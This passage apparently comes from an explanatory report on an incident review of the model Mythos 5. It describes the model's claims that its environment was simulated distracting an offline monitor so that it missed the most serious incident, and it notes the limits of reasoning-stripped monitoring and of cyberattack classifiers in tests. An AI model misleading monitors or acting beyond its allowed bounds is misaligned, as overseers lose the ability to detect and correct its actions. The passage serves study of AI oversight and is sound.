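| Internal research model | 7% | enough to detect the incident, but only because the model had described the harm |

Mythos 5's claims that the environment was simulated misled the offline monitor into missing the most serious incident. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of them. The reasoning had distracted the monitor, but removing reasoning isn't a general solution, because the monitor caught the research model only through what that model had written.

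The classifiers that stop users from carrying out cyberattacks with Claude would have blocked all three main incidents. But Anthropic can't use them in such tests, because they would block the tests too. Anthropic has since built monitors that reliably catch the behavior, which is to be expected because it already knew about the incidents when it designed them.

The most direct missed opportunity came when Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early environments for teaching appropriate boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but by no more than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it more pleasant to use. Anthropic released that version, and now considers leaving out the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior. In the later experiment with more of these environments,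 the average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic could measure that difference only because it knew by then which behavior to test for.
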